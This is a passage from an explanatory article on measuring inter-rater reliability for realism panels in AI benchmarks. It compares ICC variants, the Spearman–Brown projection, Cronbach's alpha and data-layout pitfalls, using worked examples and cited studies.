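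| Average, one-way | ICC(2) | ICC(1,k) | ICC(k) | 0.44 |
| Average, agreement | – | ICC(2,k) | ICC(A,k) | 0.62 |
| Average, consistency | – | ICC(3,k) | ICC(C,k) | 0.91 |

All six values come from the same 24 ratings. An article that reported only "ICC = 0.91" and one that reported only "ICC = 0.17" would give opposite impressions of the same judges, although both values are correctly calculated. The single-rater values differ so much because the judges differ in leniency. Their mean scores are 7.67, 2.50, 4.33 and 6.67, and the first judge's lowest score is above the second judge's highest. Differences in leniency account for about 59% of the variance in these data, compared with 12% in the example table. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that researchers who want to defend a rating procedure can search the many available coefficients for the most flattering one.

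R packages also use the name ICC2 for different statistics. R Documentation's *Intraclass Correlations (ICC1, ICC2, ICC3 from Shrout and Fleiss)*, the help page for the package psych, lists six results as ICC1, ICC2, ICC3, ICC1k, ICC2k and ICC3k. In psych, ICC2 means ICC(2,1). In the package multilevel, it means the reliability of group means, as Bliese explains in *Intraclass Correlation Coefficient 2 or ICC(2) from an aov model*. For the example table, ICC2 would be 0.27 in psych and 0.63 in multilevel. Alain D. (2015), in *GmeanRel vs. mult.icc*, posted multilevel output with an ICC1 of 0.129 and an ICC2 of 0.917. Anyone who read that ICC2 in psych's sense would think that a single rating was extremely reliable.

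The psych help page also contradicts itself. It says ICC2 removes mean differences between judges, but its ICC2 formula keeps them in the denominator as error.

Programs that label their results in words are less likely to cause confusion. Stata's *icc* command labels its two results "Individual" and "Average" and prints the model and the type of agreement above them. SPSS distinguishes single from average measures and has the user choose the model and type. People can still describe the results ambiguously. NeoAcademic's *Computing Intraclass Correlations (ICC) as Estimates of Interrater Reliability in SPSS* (2011), a popular tutorial, uses "ICC(2)" for the two-way random model as a whole. Bliese uses the term differently, and in Shrout and Fleiss's system the name is incomplete.

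*Annual noise exposure among Malaysian young adults*, a 2026 study that tested a questionnaire's reliability with psych, labels its model ICC3 but describes it as measuring absolute agreement. In psych, ICC3 measures consistency, so a reader can't tell whether the label or the description is wrong.

A benchmark builder can avoid all this by describing the statistic in a sentence, such as "the reliability of one rater's score, with leniency counted as error, from a crossed design of five raters and eight scenarios". Ten Hove and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the variance components. With the three variances from the example table, a reader can calculate any of the single-rater forms, including those the builder did not need.

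### Why the value depends on the scenarios

ICC(1) depends on the targets as well as the raters, as with Hallgren's two clinics. Splitting the example table in two shows how large this effect can be. One half contains the scenarios with the highest and lowest means (S1, S2, S7 and S8), and the other contains those in the middle (S3 to S6).

| Scenarios | MSW | MSB | ICC(1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
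| S1, S2, S7, S8 | 0.375 | 2.40 | 0.52 |
| S3, S4, S5, S6 | 0.400 | 0.05 | −0.21 |
| All eight | 0.3875 | 1.054 | 0.26 |

MSW is almost the same in both halves, so the same five people disagree by about the same amount in each. But ICC(1) is 0.52 where the scenarios differ a lot and negative where they hardly differ. A share of variance can't be negative, but the estimate falls below zero when the scenario means vary less than expected from noise alone. A negative value is best read as no detectable difference between the scenarios. Picking the scenarios by their own ratings exaggerates the contrast between the halves. Still, a builder who rated a set of scenarios, discarded the worst and had the rest rated again should expect a lower ICC(1), even from equally careful raters.

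A higher ICC can reflect larger differences between tasks rather than more consistent results. Mustahsan and colleagues tested two models with web search on the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require tools. GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly, with an ICC of 0.304, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly, with an ICC of 0.629. The paper concludes that GPT-5 was far more consistent from run to run. But GPT-4o failed nearly every task, so its scores could not differ much between tasks. For answers marked right or wrong, the total variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share correct, which gives 0.062 for GPT-4o and 0.247 for GPT-5. The variance due to noise is the total multiplied by (1 − ICC), or about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-5's results on a given task therefore had about twice the variance between runs, and its ICC was higher because its variance between tasks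 was greater by an even larger factor.

Pooling different kinds of items can also inflate an ICC. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six language models score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The reliability of the models' average score was 0.944 across all the items, but only 0.573 within the benchmark for summaries and 0.632 within the one for open-ended answers. The researchers call this a "reliability illusion", because benchmarks with clear right answers dominate the pooled figure. Averages are more reliable than single ratings, but pooling affects both. The same could happen to a realism panel that covers several trades. If the battery scenarios are all poor and the chiller scenarios all good, one ICC for the whole benchmark may be high even though raters can't tell a better chiller scenario from a worse one.

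### Verbal labels

Researchers often describe an ICC with a word like "good", but the published scales for doing this differ. Two common ones come from Cicchetti (1994) and Koo and Li (2016).

| Label | Cicchetti | Koo and Li |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | Below 0.40 | Below 0.50 |
| Fair or moderate | 0.40 to 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| Good | 0.60 to 0.74 | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| Excellent | 0.75 and above | Above 0.90 |

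An ICC of 0.80 is thus excellent on Cicchetti's scale but good on Koo and Li's. Authors sometimes confuse the two scales. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* reports an ICC(1,1) of 0.751 and calls it good, which matches Koo and Li's scale. But the scale it prints and credits to Koo and Li is Cicchetti's, on which 0.751 is excellent.

Organizational researchers judge ICC(1) by a very different standard. LeBreton and Senter, in *Answers to 20 questions about interrater reliability and interrater agreement* (2008), treat it as an effect size and consider a value of about 0.25 large. Researchers in this field typically ask team members to describe something about their team, such as its working climate, and test whether the answers depend on which team a person belongs to. Individuals differ in so many ways that group membership rarely explains much of the variation in answers. Shieh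 cites a review of climate studies in which ICC(1) ranged from 0 to 0.5, with a median of about 0.12, and reports that values for school performance generally lie between 0.10 and 0.25.

In a realism panel, the scenario takes the place of the team. The example table's 0.26 is a large effect and AssetOpsBench's 0.233 is a nearly large one, but both values also count as poor reliability. The scenario being rated makes a substantial difference to a practitioner's score, yet about three quarters of the variance in single scores comes from something else, so a builder should not delete a scenario because one person disliked it. The effect-size label helps a builder decide whether the panel detected any differences between scenarios, and the reliability labels help in deciding whether to trust one rater.

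Neither kind of label reflects the uncertainty of the estimate, which is large for small panels. Shrout and Fleiss's formula gives the example table's ICC(1) a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.68, which spans poor to good on Cicchetti's scale, so the interval is more informative than the label for a panel of this size. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* notes that Koo and Li ask authors to report the interval along with the model, the type of agreement and whether the figure is for single or average ratings.

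## ICC(2): how reliable the panel's average is

Benchmark builders usually decide whether to keep a scenario based on the panel's average score. ICC(2) is the reliability of that average. In the example table it is 0.63, compared with 0.26 for a single rating.

### Why averages are more reliable

In the model behind ICC(1), every rating of scenario i contains the same scenario effect sᵢ, so averaging the ratings leaves sᵢ unchanged. The noise differs between raters, with some scoring the scenario too high and others too low, so averaging partly cancels it.

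If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the sum of k errors has variance kσ²w. Dividing a sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves σ²w/k. An average of five ratings therefore has all of the scenario variance and only a fifth of the noise variance. With the variances from the example table, this gives:

| Raters averaged | Scenario variance | Noise variance | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
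| 1 | 0.133 | 0.388 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.133 | 0.078 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.133 | 0.016 | 0.90 |

The last row is a projection that assumes 20 more raters would behave like the first five. The 25 raters would disagree with one another as much as the five do, but their average would be more reliable.

Like ICC(1), ICC(2) is a correlation. If a second panel of five similar raters scored the same scenarios, its averages should correlate with the first panel's at about 0.63.

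### The Spearman–Brown formula

The reliability of an average of k ratings is σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²w/k). To express this in terms of the reliability of one rating, ρ, set the total variance of a single rating to 1. The scenario variance is then ρ and the noise variance is 1 − ρ. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by k gives:

ICC(2) = kρ / (kρ + 1 − ρ) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. It was first used to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it is lengthened, and here raters take the place of test questions. For the example table, it gives 5 × 0.256 / (1 + 4 × 0.256) = 0.63.

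The mean squares lead to the same result. MSB − MSW estimates kσ²ₛ and MSW estimates σ²w, so MSB estimates the sum of the two. Substituting these into kσ²ₛ / (kσ²ₛ + σ²w) gives:

ICC(2) = (MSB − MSW) / MSB = (1.054 − 0.3875) / 1.054 = 0.63

Like ICC(1), ICC(2) counts differences in raters' leniency as noise. Shrout and Fleiss also give average-rating versions of the two-way forms. For the example table, ICC(2,k) is 0.65 and ICC(3,k) is 0.69. ICC(3,k) is the same as Cronbach's alpha when the raters are in the columns.

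### How many raters a panel needs

AssetOpsBench reported an ICC(1) of 0.233. The Spearman–Brown formula uses this single-rater value to estimate how reliable the average would be for panels of different sizes.

| Raters | Reliability of the average |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.75 |
| 14 | 0.81 |
| 25 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.90 |

Solving the formula for k gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability R:

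k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R))

With ρ = 0.233, a reliability of 0.80 requires 14 raters and 0.90 requires 30. The first few raters help most. Going from one rater to five adds 0.37 to the reliability, while going from 25 to 30 adds less than 0.02.

Improving the individual ratings can be cheaper than recruiting more raters. If clearer anchors on the rating form raised ICC(1) from 0.233 to 0.40, the panel would need six raters instead of 14 to reach an ICC(2) of 0.80.

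A threshold for ICC(2) is a weak test of the raters, because a builder can pass almost any threshold by enlarging the panel, provided the raters detect some difference between scenarios. Many researchers treat 0.70 as the minimum for an acceptable measure. By the formula, eight raters reach it when ICC(1) is 0.233, and 21 reach it when ICC(1) is only 0.10.

The projection assumes the new raters are as good as the old ones. If a builder has already recruited all the experienced chiller engineers and fills the remaining places with trainees, the average will probably be less reliable than the formula predicts.

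### A high ICC(2) without agreement

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 language models' answers to invented messages about mental health. After training together for 90 minutes, they independently scored eight aspects of each answer from 1 to 5. Over all the scores, the reliability was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 25 psychiatrists who disagreed just as much would have a reliability of 0.90.

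The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, or how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of an AI system. Rater A gave 170 answers a 4 on this question, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging these two scores gives each of the 163 answers a 3, which neither rater thought was right.

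Jafari and colleagues argue, correctly, that a larger panel cannot resolve this kind of disagreement, but it would still make the average more reliable. The single-rater value for boundaries was 0.087, so the average of 42 similar raters would have a reliability of 0.80, though the two views of what an AI should say would remain just as far apart.

The same thing can happen in a realism panel. Suppose ten site engineers and ten office planners rate three scenarios on the example table's scale. All 20 give the first scenario a 3 and the second a 1. The third is a vague request of a kind that engineers receive every week and planners never see, so the engineers give it a 3 and the planners a 1. The averages are 3, 1 and 2, and ICC(2) is 0.98. Another panel with the same mix would also average 2, or "realistic", on the third scenario, although nobody on either panel would have rated it a 2.

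A builder can detect such camps by checking how each scenario's scores are distributed and averaging each group separately. Whether the camps matter depends on what the ratings are for. Rater C gave 92% of the answers a 2 for boundaries, which lowers the averages but hardly affects their order. The split over the third scenario is more serious because the two groups disagree about whether it belongs in the benchmark.

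### Errors that raters share

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between raters. Suppose all the raters work for one company, where engineers always refer to machines by an internal code. They may all mark down a scenario that uses the manufacturer's name, even though most of the industry would find it normal. Raters can also share errors because they had the same training or the instructions on the rating form misled them all.

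In the model, a shared error is an extra term bᵢ that is the same for every rater of scenario i. Averaging the ratings leaves both bᵢ and sᵢ unchanged, and the calculation cannot separate them. ICC(2) therefore includes the variance of shared errors as if it came from real differences between scenarios. If half of the example table's scenario variance came from shared errors, ICC(2) would still be 0.63, but real differences in realism would account for only 0.32 of the variance in the averages. With 25 raters, ICC(2) would be 0.90 and the real share 0.45, and adding more raters from the same source could not raise that share above one half.

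Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes a similar problem in benchmarks where a language model plays the user. If the simulated users don't behave like real ones, all the raters are judging the same distorted conversations. In one set of tests that Caban cites, an agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the users. Raters who saw conversations from only one simulator could not have noticed this difference.

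The best protection is to recruit raters who are unlikely to make the same errors, for example people from several employers. Five engineers from five companies may have a lower ICC(2) than five from one company but still give a better estimate of what the industry considers realistic.

Discussion between raters creates shared errors too. In their guidelines, ten Hove and colleagues say that an ICC no longer measures reliability if raters decided on their scores together. One persuasive engineer could move every rater's score for a scenario in the same direction, and ICC(2) would probably rise.

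### The average's reliability does not apply to one reviewer

Shrout and Fleiss discuss a 1972 study in which 30 observers rated how warm 15 people seemed. The researcher correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the average rating, but then drew conclusions about how single observers perceive warmth. The researcher didn't report the reliability of a single observer, which was below 0.30. Reversing the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.23, almost the same as AssetOpsBench's ICC(1). Shrout and Fleiss advise reporting the reliability of both the average and a single observer in such cases.

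The k in the formula has to be the number of ratings averaged into each score the benchmark builder will use. Suppose 25 practitioners rate the first version of a benchmark and ICC(2) is 0.88. For the second version, the builder sends each new scenario to only one of those practitioners. The builder could mistakenly assume that 0.88 applies to the new scores too, but their reliability is about 0.23 because each is a single rating.

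### Confidence intervals and standard errors

ICC(2) equals 1 − 1/F, where F = MSB/MSW, so its confidence interval comes from the interval for F. F is 2.72 for the example table, and it tends to be close to 1 when scenarios don't differ. Shrout and Fleiss's method divides F by one value from the F distribution to get the lower limit and multiplies it by another to get the upper limit. With eight scenarios and five raters, these values are about 2.72 and 4.35, so the limits for F are 1.00 and 11.8. Converting these limits gives a 95% interval for ICC(2) of about 0 to 0.92, so eight scenarios are too few to show whether this panel's average is highly reliable or not reliable at all.

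With so few scenarios, ICC(2) also tends to be too low. Multiplying 1/F by (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of scenarios, removes this bias and raises the example table's value from 0.63 to 0.74. With 50 scenarios, the correction would be very small.

The uncertainty matters most when a builder uses a pilot to decide how many raters to recruit. Shrout and Fleiss recommend basing the decision on the lower limit for ICC(1) instead of the estimate. For a target of 0.75, the builder would need nine raters based on the example table's estimate of 0.26, but thousands based on its lower limit, because that limit is so close to zero. A larger pilot is the sensible response. With 40 scenarios, five raters and the same F, the lower limit would be 0.12 and the builder would need about 21 raters, which is many more than nine but possible.

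A builder who wants to know how far to trust a particular scenario's average needs its standard error, √(MSW/k). In the example table, this is √(0.3875/5) = 0.28 points, which is large on a scale from 1 to 3. If the builder keeps scenarios that average at least 2, then S3, S4, S5 and S6 are all within one standard error of the cutoff, and another panel could easily have reversed some of those decisions. Ten Hove and colleagues suggest that the standard error may be more informative than an ICC when the level of a score matters.

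When the same people rate two scenarios, differences in their leniency cancel in the comparison, and the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.321/5) = 0.36. S1 and S7 differ by 1.2 points, which is more than three standard errors. S1 and S3 differ by 0.6 points, which is less than two standard errors, so the panel provides only weak evidence that S1 is more realistic than S3.

### Planning raters and scenarios together

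Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed from the 1960s on, is a framework for planning this kind of study. First, a generalizability study uses pilot ratings to estimate how much variance comes from scenarios, leniency and the residual. A decision study then uses those variances to calculate how well other designs would work, without collecting more data.

Suppose a builder can collect 200 ratings, and every rater will score every scenario in a sample from a larger benchmark. The table below compares three ways to allocate them, using the example table's variances. It assumes ICC(1) would again be 0.26 in each study.

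| Design | Reliability of a scenario's average | 95% interval for ICC(1) | Standard error of the overall average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 scenarios, 5 raters | 0.63 | 0.12 to 0.42 | 0.14 |
| 20 scenarios, 10 raters | 0.77 | 0.13 to 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 8 scenarios, 25 raters | 0.90 | 0.11 to 0.61 | 0.15 |

Adding raters makes each scenario's average more reliable, while adding scenarios narrows the interval for ICC(1). This is because a study with eight scenarios has only eight averages for estimating how much scenarios differ, no matter how many raters it uses.

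The last column applies when a builder wants to report how realistic the whole benchmark is. The variance of the overall average is σ²ₛ/n + σ²c/k + σ²ₑ/(nk), where σ²c is the leniency variance and σ²ₑ the residual variance. Adding scenarios doesn't reduce σ²c/k, because the panel as a whole may be lenient or severe, so with five raters the standard error can't fall below 0.11 however many scenarios they rate. The middle design has the lowest standard error because it balances the number of scenarios against the number of raters.

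So a builder who wants to decide which scenarios to rewrite should spend more of the budget on raters, and one who wants to know how reliable a typical rater is should spend more on scenarios. The same framework can include other sources of variance. If the raters come from several companies, for instance, a builder could estimate how much raters' views of each scenario differ between companies, which would make part of the shared error measurable.

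ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2025), in *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability*, describe a plan of this kind for a project with 600 videos of children playing. Six assistants first rate a random sample of 60 videos, with two assistants per video. The researcher uses the variances from this pilot to decide whether one assistant per video is enough for the rest. In their earlier guidelines, ten Hove and colleagues recommend at least three raters per target for an accurate ICC, so a small realism pilot should probably use more than two.

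### Missing ratings and rotating panels

In a rotating panel, how much leniency distorts the ranking depends on how far the sets of raters overlap. In the guidelines, the error variance of an average used for ranking is:

qσ²c + σ²ₑ/k

The factor q measures how little the sets of raters overlap between scenarios. It is 0 if the same people rate every scenario and 1/k if no two scenarios share a rater. If k raters are drawn at random for each scenario from a panel of R people, q is about 1/k − 1/R.

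The next table shows the effect on rankings when each target gets three ratings. It uses the variances from the example table and from Shrout and Fleiss's data on four judges, who differed far more in leniency.

| Who gives the three ratings | Example table | Shrout and Fleiss's data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same three raters for every target | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Three drawn at random from the panel | 0.56 | 0.77 |
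| Three new raters for every target | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Rotating raters would barely lower the reliability of the example panel's average, so a builder could use rotation to spread the work, but it would lower reliability substantially for the four judges. A builder can find out which case applies by running a small pilot in which everyone rates the same scenarios.

If the builder compares averages with a fixed cutoff, overlap makes no difference, and the values in the bottom row apply to all three designs.

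If some scenarios have fewer ratings than others, the guidelines replace k with the harmonic mean of the number of ratings per scenario, which gives more weight to scenarios with few ratings. If half the scenarios have five ratings and half have one, the harmonic mean is 1.67, while the ordinary mean is 3.

The software that accompanies the 2025 article prints several ICCs, which are easy to confuse. In its worked example, six raters assessed the communication skills of 29 student clinicians, with two raters per student. The output includes an agreement ICC of 0.94 for an average of six raters and one of 0.83 for an average of two. Because each student had only two ratings, 0.83 is the reliability of the averages in the data, while 0.94 is a projection of what it would be if all six raters had scored every student.

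Ten Hove and colleagues used 48,000 simulated data sets, some with 80% of the ratings missing, to test several ways of estimating the variances. A random-effects model fitted by maximum likelihood, which finds the variances that make the observed ratings most probable, performed best and gave accurate ICCs within seconds. The ordinary one-way calculation understated the reliability of rankings. Even the best method gave less dependable intervals for agreement when there were few raters, because three people, for example, provide little information about how much raters in general differ in leniency.

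The simulations covered ratings that were missing by design, with raters assigned at random. Ratings that are missing because people skipped scenarios are harder to handle. If engineers skip the scenarios they find confusing, those scenarios get fewer ratings, mostly from people who were not confused by them. Their averages may then be too high, and the panel may appear to agree more than it would have if everyone had answered.

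## Cronbach's alpha and the layout of the table

Psychologists developed Cronbach's alpha for questionnaires, where each row of the data is a person and each column is a question. A realism panel's table has scenarios and raters instead, and a builder can put either in the columns. The two layouts give different alphas, and only the one with raters in the columns measures how reliably the panel's ratings distinguish the scenarios.

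### The formula

Suppose 200 people answer ten questions about anxiety and a psychologist adds up each person's answers. Alpha estimates how reliable those totals are. For a table with k columns:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the column variances / variance of the row totals)

If the columns are unrelated, the variance of the row totals equals the sum of the column variances, and alpha is 0. If the columns are identical, the variance of the totals is k times that sum, and alpha is 1.

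In the example table, the variances of the five raters' columns are 0.50, 0.27, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.57, which add up to 2.34. The row totals run from 14 for S1 and S2 down to 8 for S7 and S8, and their variance is 5.27. Alpha is therefore 1.25 × (1 − 2.34/5.27) = 0.69.

Alpha is negative when the columns tend to move in opposite directions, which often means someone coded the data wrongly. If rater C had read the scale backwards, taking 1 to mean "highly realistic", the table's alpha would be −0.47.

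Lee Cronbach made alpha famous in 1951, but *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness* (Sijtsma, 2009) traces it to earlier work. Kuder and Richardson published a version for right-or-wrong questions in 1937, Hoyt reached the same results through analysis of variance in 1941, and Guttman derived the general formula in 1945.

Hoyt's approach shows why alpha equals ICC(3,k) when the raters are in the columns. A row total is k times the row's mean, so the variance of the totals is k × MSB. Each column variance is taken around that rater's own mean, which removes leniency, and the column variances add up to MSB + (k − 1)MSE. Putting both into the formula gives:

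alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − (MSB + (k − 1)MSE) / (k × MSB)) = (MSB − MSE) / MSB

The last expression is Shrout and Fleiss's formula for ICC(3,k). For the example table it gives (1.054 − 0.321) / 1.054, which is again 0.69.

### Alpha ignores leniency

Adding a constant to a column changes neither its variance nor the variance of the row totals. If B had given every scenario one point less, alpha would still be 0.69, but every scenario's mean would fall by 0.2, and S5 would drop from 2.0 to 1.8. A builder who keeps scenarios that average at least 2 would then reject S5, and alpha would not show that the decision depended on one rater's leniency.

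The two engineers described earlier, who differed only in leniency, have an alpha of 1. Like ICC(3,1), alpha suits rankings, but ICC(2,k) is better for a cutoff.

### Alpha rises with the number of columns

The effect of the number of columns is easiest to see in a variant called standardized alpha, which depends only on k and the mean correlation between columns, r̄. *Cronbach’s Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* gives it as:

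standardized alpha = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula with the mean correlation in place of a single rating's reliability. With many columns, alpha can be high even when the correlations between them are very weak. If r̄ is 0.10, alpha is 0.36 with five columns, 0.74 with 25 and 0.92 with 100.

Like a high ICC(2), a high alpha doesn't show that the raters rate the scenarios similarly. In the example table, the ten correlations between pairs of raters average 0.31, but they range from −0.37 for B and E to 0.71 for C and D. A builder can print these correlations in a few seconds, and they show much more about the panel than alpha does.

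Many programs also print what alpha would be with each column removed in turn. Without E, the example table's alpha would rise from 0.69 to 0.76. A psychologist might reasonably drop a question on this basis after checking its content. Dropping a rater is harder to justify, because E may know something about the scenarios that the others don't, and alpha would rise partly because a dissenting opinion had been removed.

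*The Relationship Between Unstandardized and Standardized Alpha, True Reliability* warns that popular programs print both unstandardized and standardized alpha, which tempts people to report the larger one. The two agree to two decimals for the example table, but they can differ more when some raters' scores vary much more than others'. A builder who averages the raw scores should report unstandardized alpha, because standardized alpha describes an average taken after rescaling every rater's scores to the same variance.

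### The same ratings in two layouts

Alpha treats the rows of the table as the targets. Transposing the example table, so that each rater has a row and each scenario has a column, makes the raters the targets.

| Rows | Columns | Sum of column variances | Variance of row totals | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 scenarios | 5 raters | 2.34 | 5.27 | 0.69 |
| 5 raters | 8 scenarios | 3.10 | 6.80 | 0.62 |

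The 0.69 measures how reliably the panel's average separates more realistic scenarios from less realistic ones. The 0.62 measures how reliably a rater's total over the eight scenarios separates lenient raters from strict ones. B's total is 21 and C's is 14, and an alpha of 0.62 means that another eight scenarios of the same kind would probably show a similar difference. A builder could use this to adjust the scores for leniency, but it is not evidence about how realistic any scenario is.

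Here the two values are close enough that a mix-up would be easy to miss, but the wrong layout gives a higher alpha as the number of scenarios grows. If the same five people had rated 100 scenarios and the variances had stayed the same, alpha would still be about 0.69 with raters in the columns, because the panel still has five members, but it would be 0.95 with scenarios in the columns. The builder would then report excellent reliability, although the 0.95 reflects how precisely the ratings identify which raters are generous.

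The layout behind AssetOpsBench's alpha of 0.887 therefore matters as much as the value.

### What the software expects

The mix-up is easy to make because online forms usually export one row per respondent. That layout is correct for a questionnaire, where the respondents are the targets. In a realism panel the respondents are the raters, so the builder has to transpose the export before computing alpha.

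Functions for ICCs and kappa have their own requirements. The table lists what some common ones need for a realism panel.

| Program | Function | Input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R, package psych | alpha, ICC | One row per scenario, one column per rater |
| R, package irr | icc, kappam.fleiss | One row per scenario, one column per rater |
| R, package multilevel | ICC1, ICC2 | A fitted analysis of variance, from data with one row per rating |
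| SPSS | Reliability Analysis | One row per scenario, one column per rater |
| Stata | alpha | One row per scenario, one column per rater |
| Stata | icc | One row per rating, with its scenario and rater |
| Python, package pingouin | intraclass_corr | One row per rating, with its scenario and rater |
| Python, package statsmodels | fleiss_kappa | One row per scenario, one column per category, containing counts |

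Functions that take scenarios as rows and raters as columns can't detect a transposed table, because it is still a valid table of numbers. If a builder gives psych's ICC function the example table with raters as rows, the one-way results are 0.09 for a single rating and 0.45 for an average, instead of 0.26 and 0.63. This mistake is less likely when the table has one row per rating, because the builder has to name the scenario and rater columns.

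The safest routine is to convert the export once into a list with one row per rating and columns for rater, scenario, question and score, and to build every other table from that list. The question column matters if the form asked separately about wording, data and task, because the export then has three columns for each scenario, and transposing it would treat each question as a separate scenario.

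SPSS also prints the number of "items" beside alpha, which should equal the number of raters. If it equals the number of scenarios, the table's rows and columns are swapped.

SPSS drops every row with a missing value before it computes alpha. In HAS-Bench's rotating design, every row would have a missing value, so SPSS would have nothing left to analyse.

### The dispute over alpha

Alpha is also one of the most criticized statistics in psychology. *Thanks Coefficient Alpha, We'll Take It From Here* (McNeish, 2017) reviewed 118 articles from three leading journals that reported a scale's reliability, and 109 of them used only alpha. The paper lists four assumptions behind alpha: all questions reflect the thing being measured to the same degree, answers are continuous and normally distributed, errors are uncorrelated, and the questions measure only one thing.

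The first assumption is a version of essential tau-equivalence, which Sijtsma defines as the condition that people's true scores on any two questions differ only by a constant. If this condition fails and errors are uncorrelated, alpha is lower than the true reliability. McNeish cites a simulation in which the shortfall reached 20%, enough to give a scale with a reliability of 0.70 an alpha in the mid-0.50s.

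Sijtsma therefore recommends other statistics, above all the greatest lower bound, which is the smallest reliability compatible with the observed variances and covariances. In a survey of how 828 people coped with the smell of a nearby factory, alpha was 0.778 and the greatest lower bound was 0.852. But Sijtsma notes that estimates of this bound can be too high even with 1,000 respondents, although the bias seems small for tests with fewer than ten questions. A realism panel's table often has only a few dozen rows, one per scenario, so a higher value alone isn't a good reason for a builder to switch to the greatest lower bound.

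Raykov and Marcoulides answered the criticism of alpha in *Thanks Coefficient Alpha, We Still Need You!*, arguing that it remains a useful estimate under suitable conditions. Sijtsma's later position is milder than the 2009 title suggests. In *Part II*, Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) argue that a lower bound is useful for judging a test's quality, even when the questions are not tau-equivalent.

For raters, tau-equivalence would mean that their true opinions differ only in leniency, which is unlikely because practitioners know different things. If B scored S8 highly because B's plant does get such requests, B would give the same score next month. The average of these same five people would then be more repeatable than alpha indicates, which is the underestimate the critics mean. But a builder usually wants to know whether five other engineers, who would not share B's knowledge, would produce similar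 averages.

Ellis (2021), in *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities*, defends a reading of alpha that fits this purpose. If both the rows and the columns are random samples from larger populations, alpha is a slightly biased but consistent estimate of how well the row averages generalize to other columns from the same population. On this reading, the builder needs to recruit raters who resemble a random sample of practitioners, but their opinions can differ by more than a constant.

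The builder will average the actual 1s, 2s and 3s, so the relevant reliability is that of this average, including the effect of the coarse scale. The assumption of continuous scores therefore matters less than it may seem, although McNeish is right that a scale with very few points, like this three-point one, tends to weaken correlations.

Correlated errors are a more serious problem for a realism panel. Raykov (2004) says that they can make alpha either too low or too high, while Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Rejoinder*, say that alpha cannot exceed the reliability. They disagree largely because they define error differently. The classical theory that Sijtsma uses assumes that errors are uncorrelated, so anything that raters share is part of the true score. If five engineers from one company shared certain habits, Raykov would call those habits a correlated error that inflates alpha. In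 the classical theory, alpha would be a valid lower bound on the reliability of a score that partly measures those habits. Either way, the shared habits contribute to alpha, as they do to ICC(2).

The most practically important criticism of alpha is that a high value doesn't prove that all the columns measure the same thing, though many researchers take it as proof. Sijtsma shows this with three imaginary six-question tests that all have an alpha of 0.53. In the first, the questions form three pairs that correlate at 0.80 within a pair and not at all between pairs. In the second, they form two groups of three that correlate at 0.40 within a group and not at all between groups. In the third, all six questions correlate with each other at 0.16.

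If the columns are raters, the first test describes a panel with three separate ideas of realism, each shared by two raters who agree closely. The third describes a panel with one shared idea and a lot of noise. More raters and better anchors would help the third panel, while the first needs to settle what "realistic" means before rating anything else. The difference between these panels would show in the correlations between raters but not in alpha.

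Adding raters can raise alpha despite such a split. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, calculated alpha for hypothetical tests with different numbers of questions and unrelated dimensions. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* reports one of the results. With three independent dimensions and correlations of 0.30, alpha is 0.28 for six questions and 0.64 for 18. These values follow if questions on the same dimension have a correlation of 0.30 and all others are uncorrelated. A panel of 18 raters split into three groups in this way would therefore have an alpha not far below the example table's, even though most pairs of raters gave uncorrelated ratings.

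### A high alpha from one rater per transcript

The columns can also be questions on a rating form, in which case alpha may not measure agreement between raters. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a language model that interviewed patients played by psychiatrists. Another 15 psychiatrists graded the 120 transcripts, with one psychiatrist per transcript. Alpha was 0.963 for the 18 questions about clinical skills, based on the 70 transcripts for which the graders had answered every question. It was 0.925 for four questions about the diagnosis.

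The rows here are transcripts and the columns are questions. Alpha shows that transcripts with a high score on one question tended to have high scores on the others. Schmidgall and colleagues say they cannot estimate reproducibility across raters, because all of a transcript's scores came from the same psychiatrist. They add that values above 0.95 may indicate redundant questions or a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every answer.

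Alpha also depends on the number of columns. If the questions have similar variances, an alpha of 0.963 from 18 questions implies a mean correlation of about 0.59, while the lower alpha of 0.925 from the four diagnosis questions implies a higher mean correlation of about 0.76.

In this layout, differences in leniency between graders can even raise alpha. Suppose two psychiatrists each grade half of a set of equally good transcripts. One gives scores around 4 on all 18 questions and the other around 2, with random variation from question to question (a variance of 0.5). Alpha would be about 0.97, although the only real difference in the data is between the two graders. If both had graded every transcript, an alpha computed with the psychiatrists in the columns would be close to zero.

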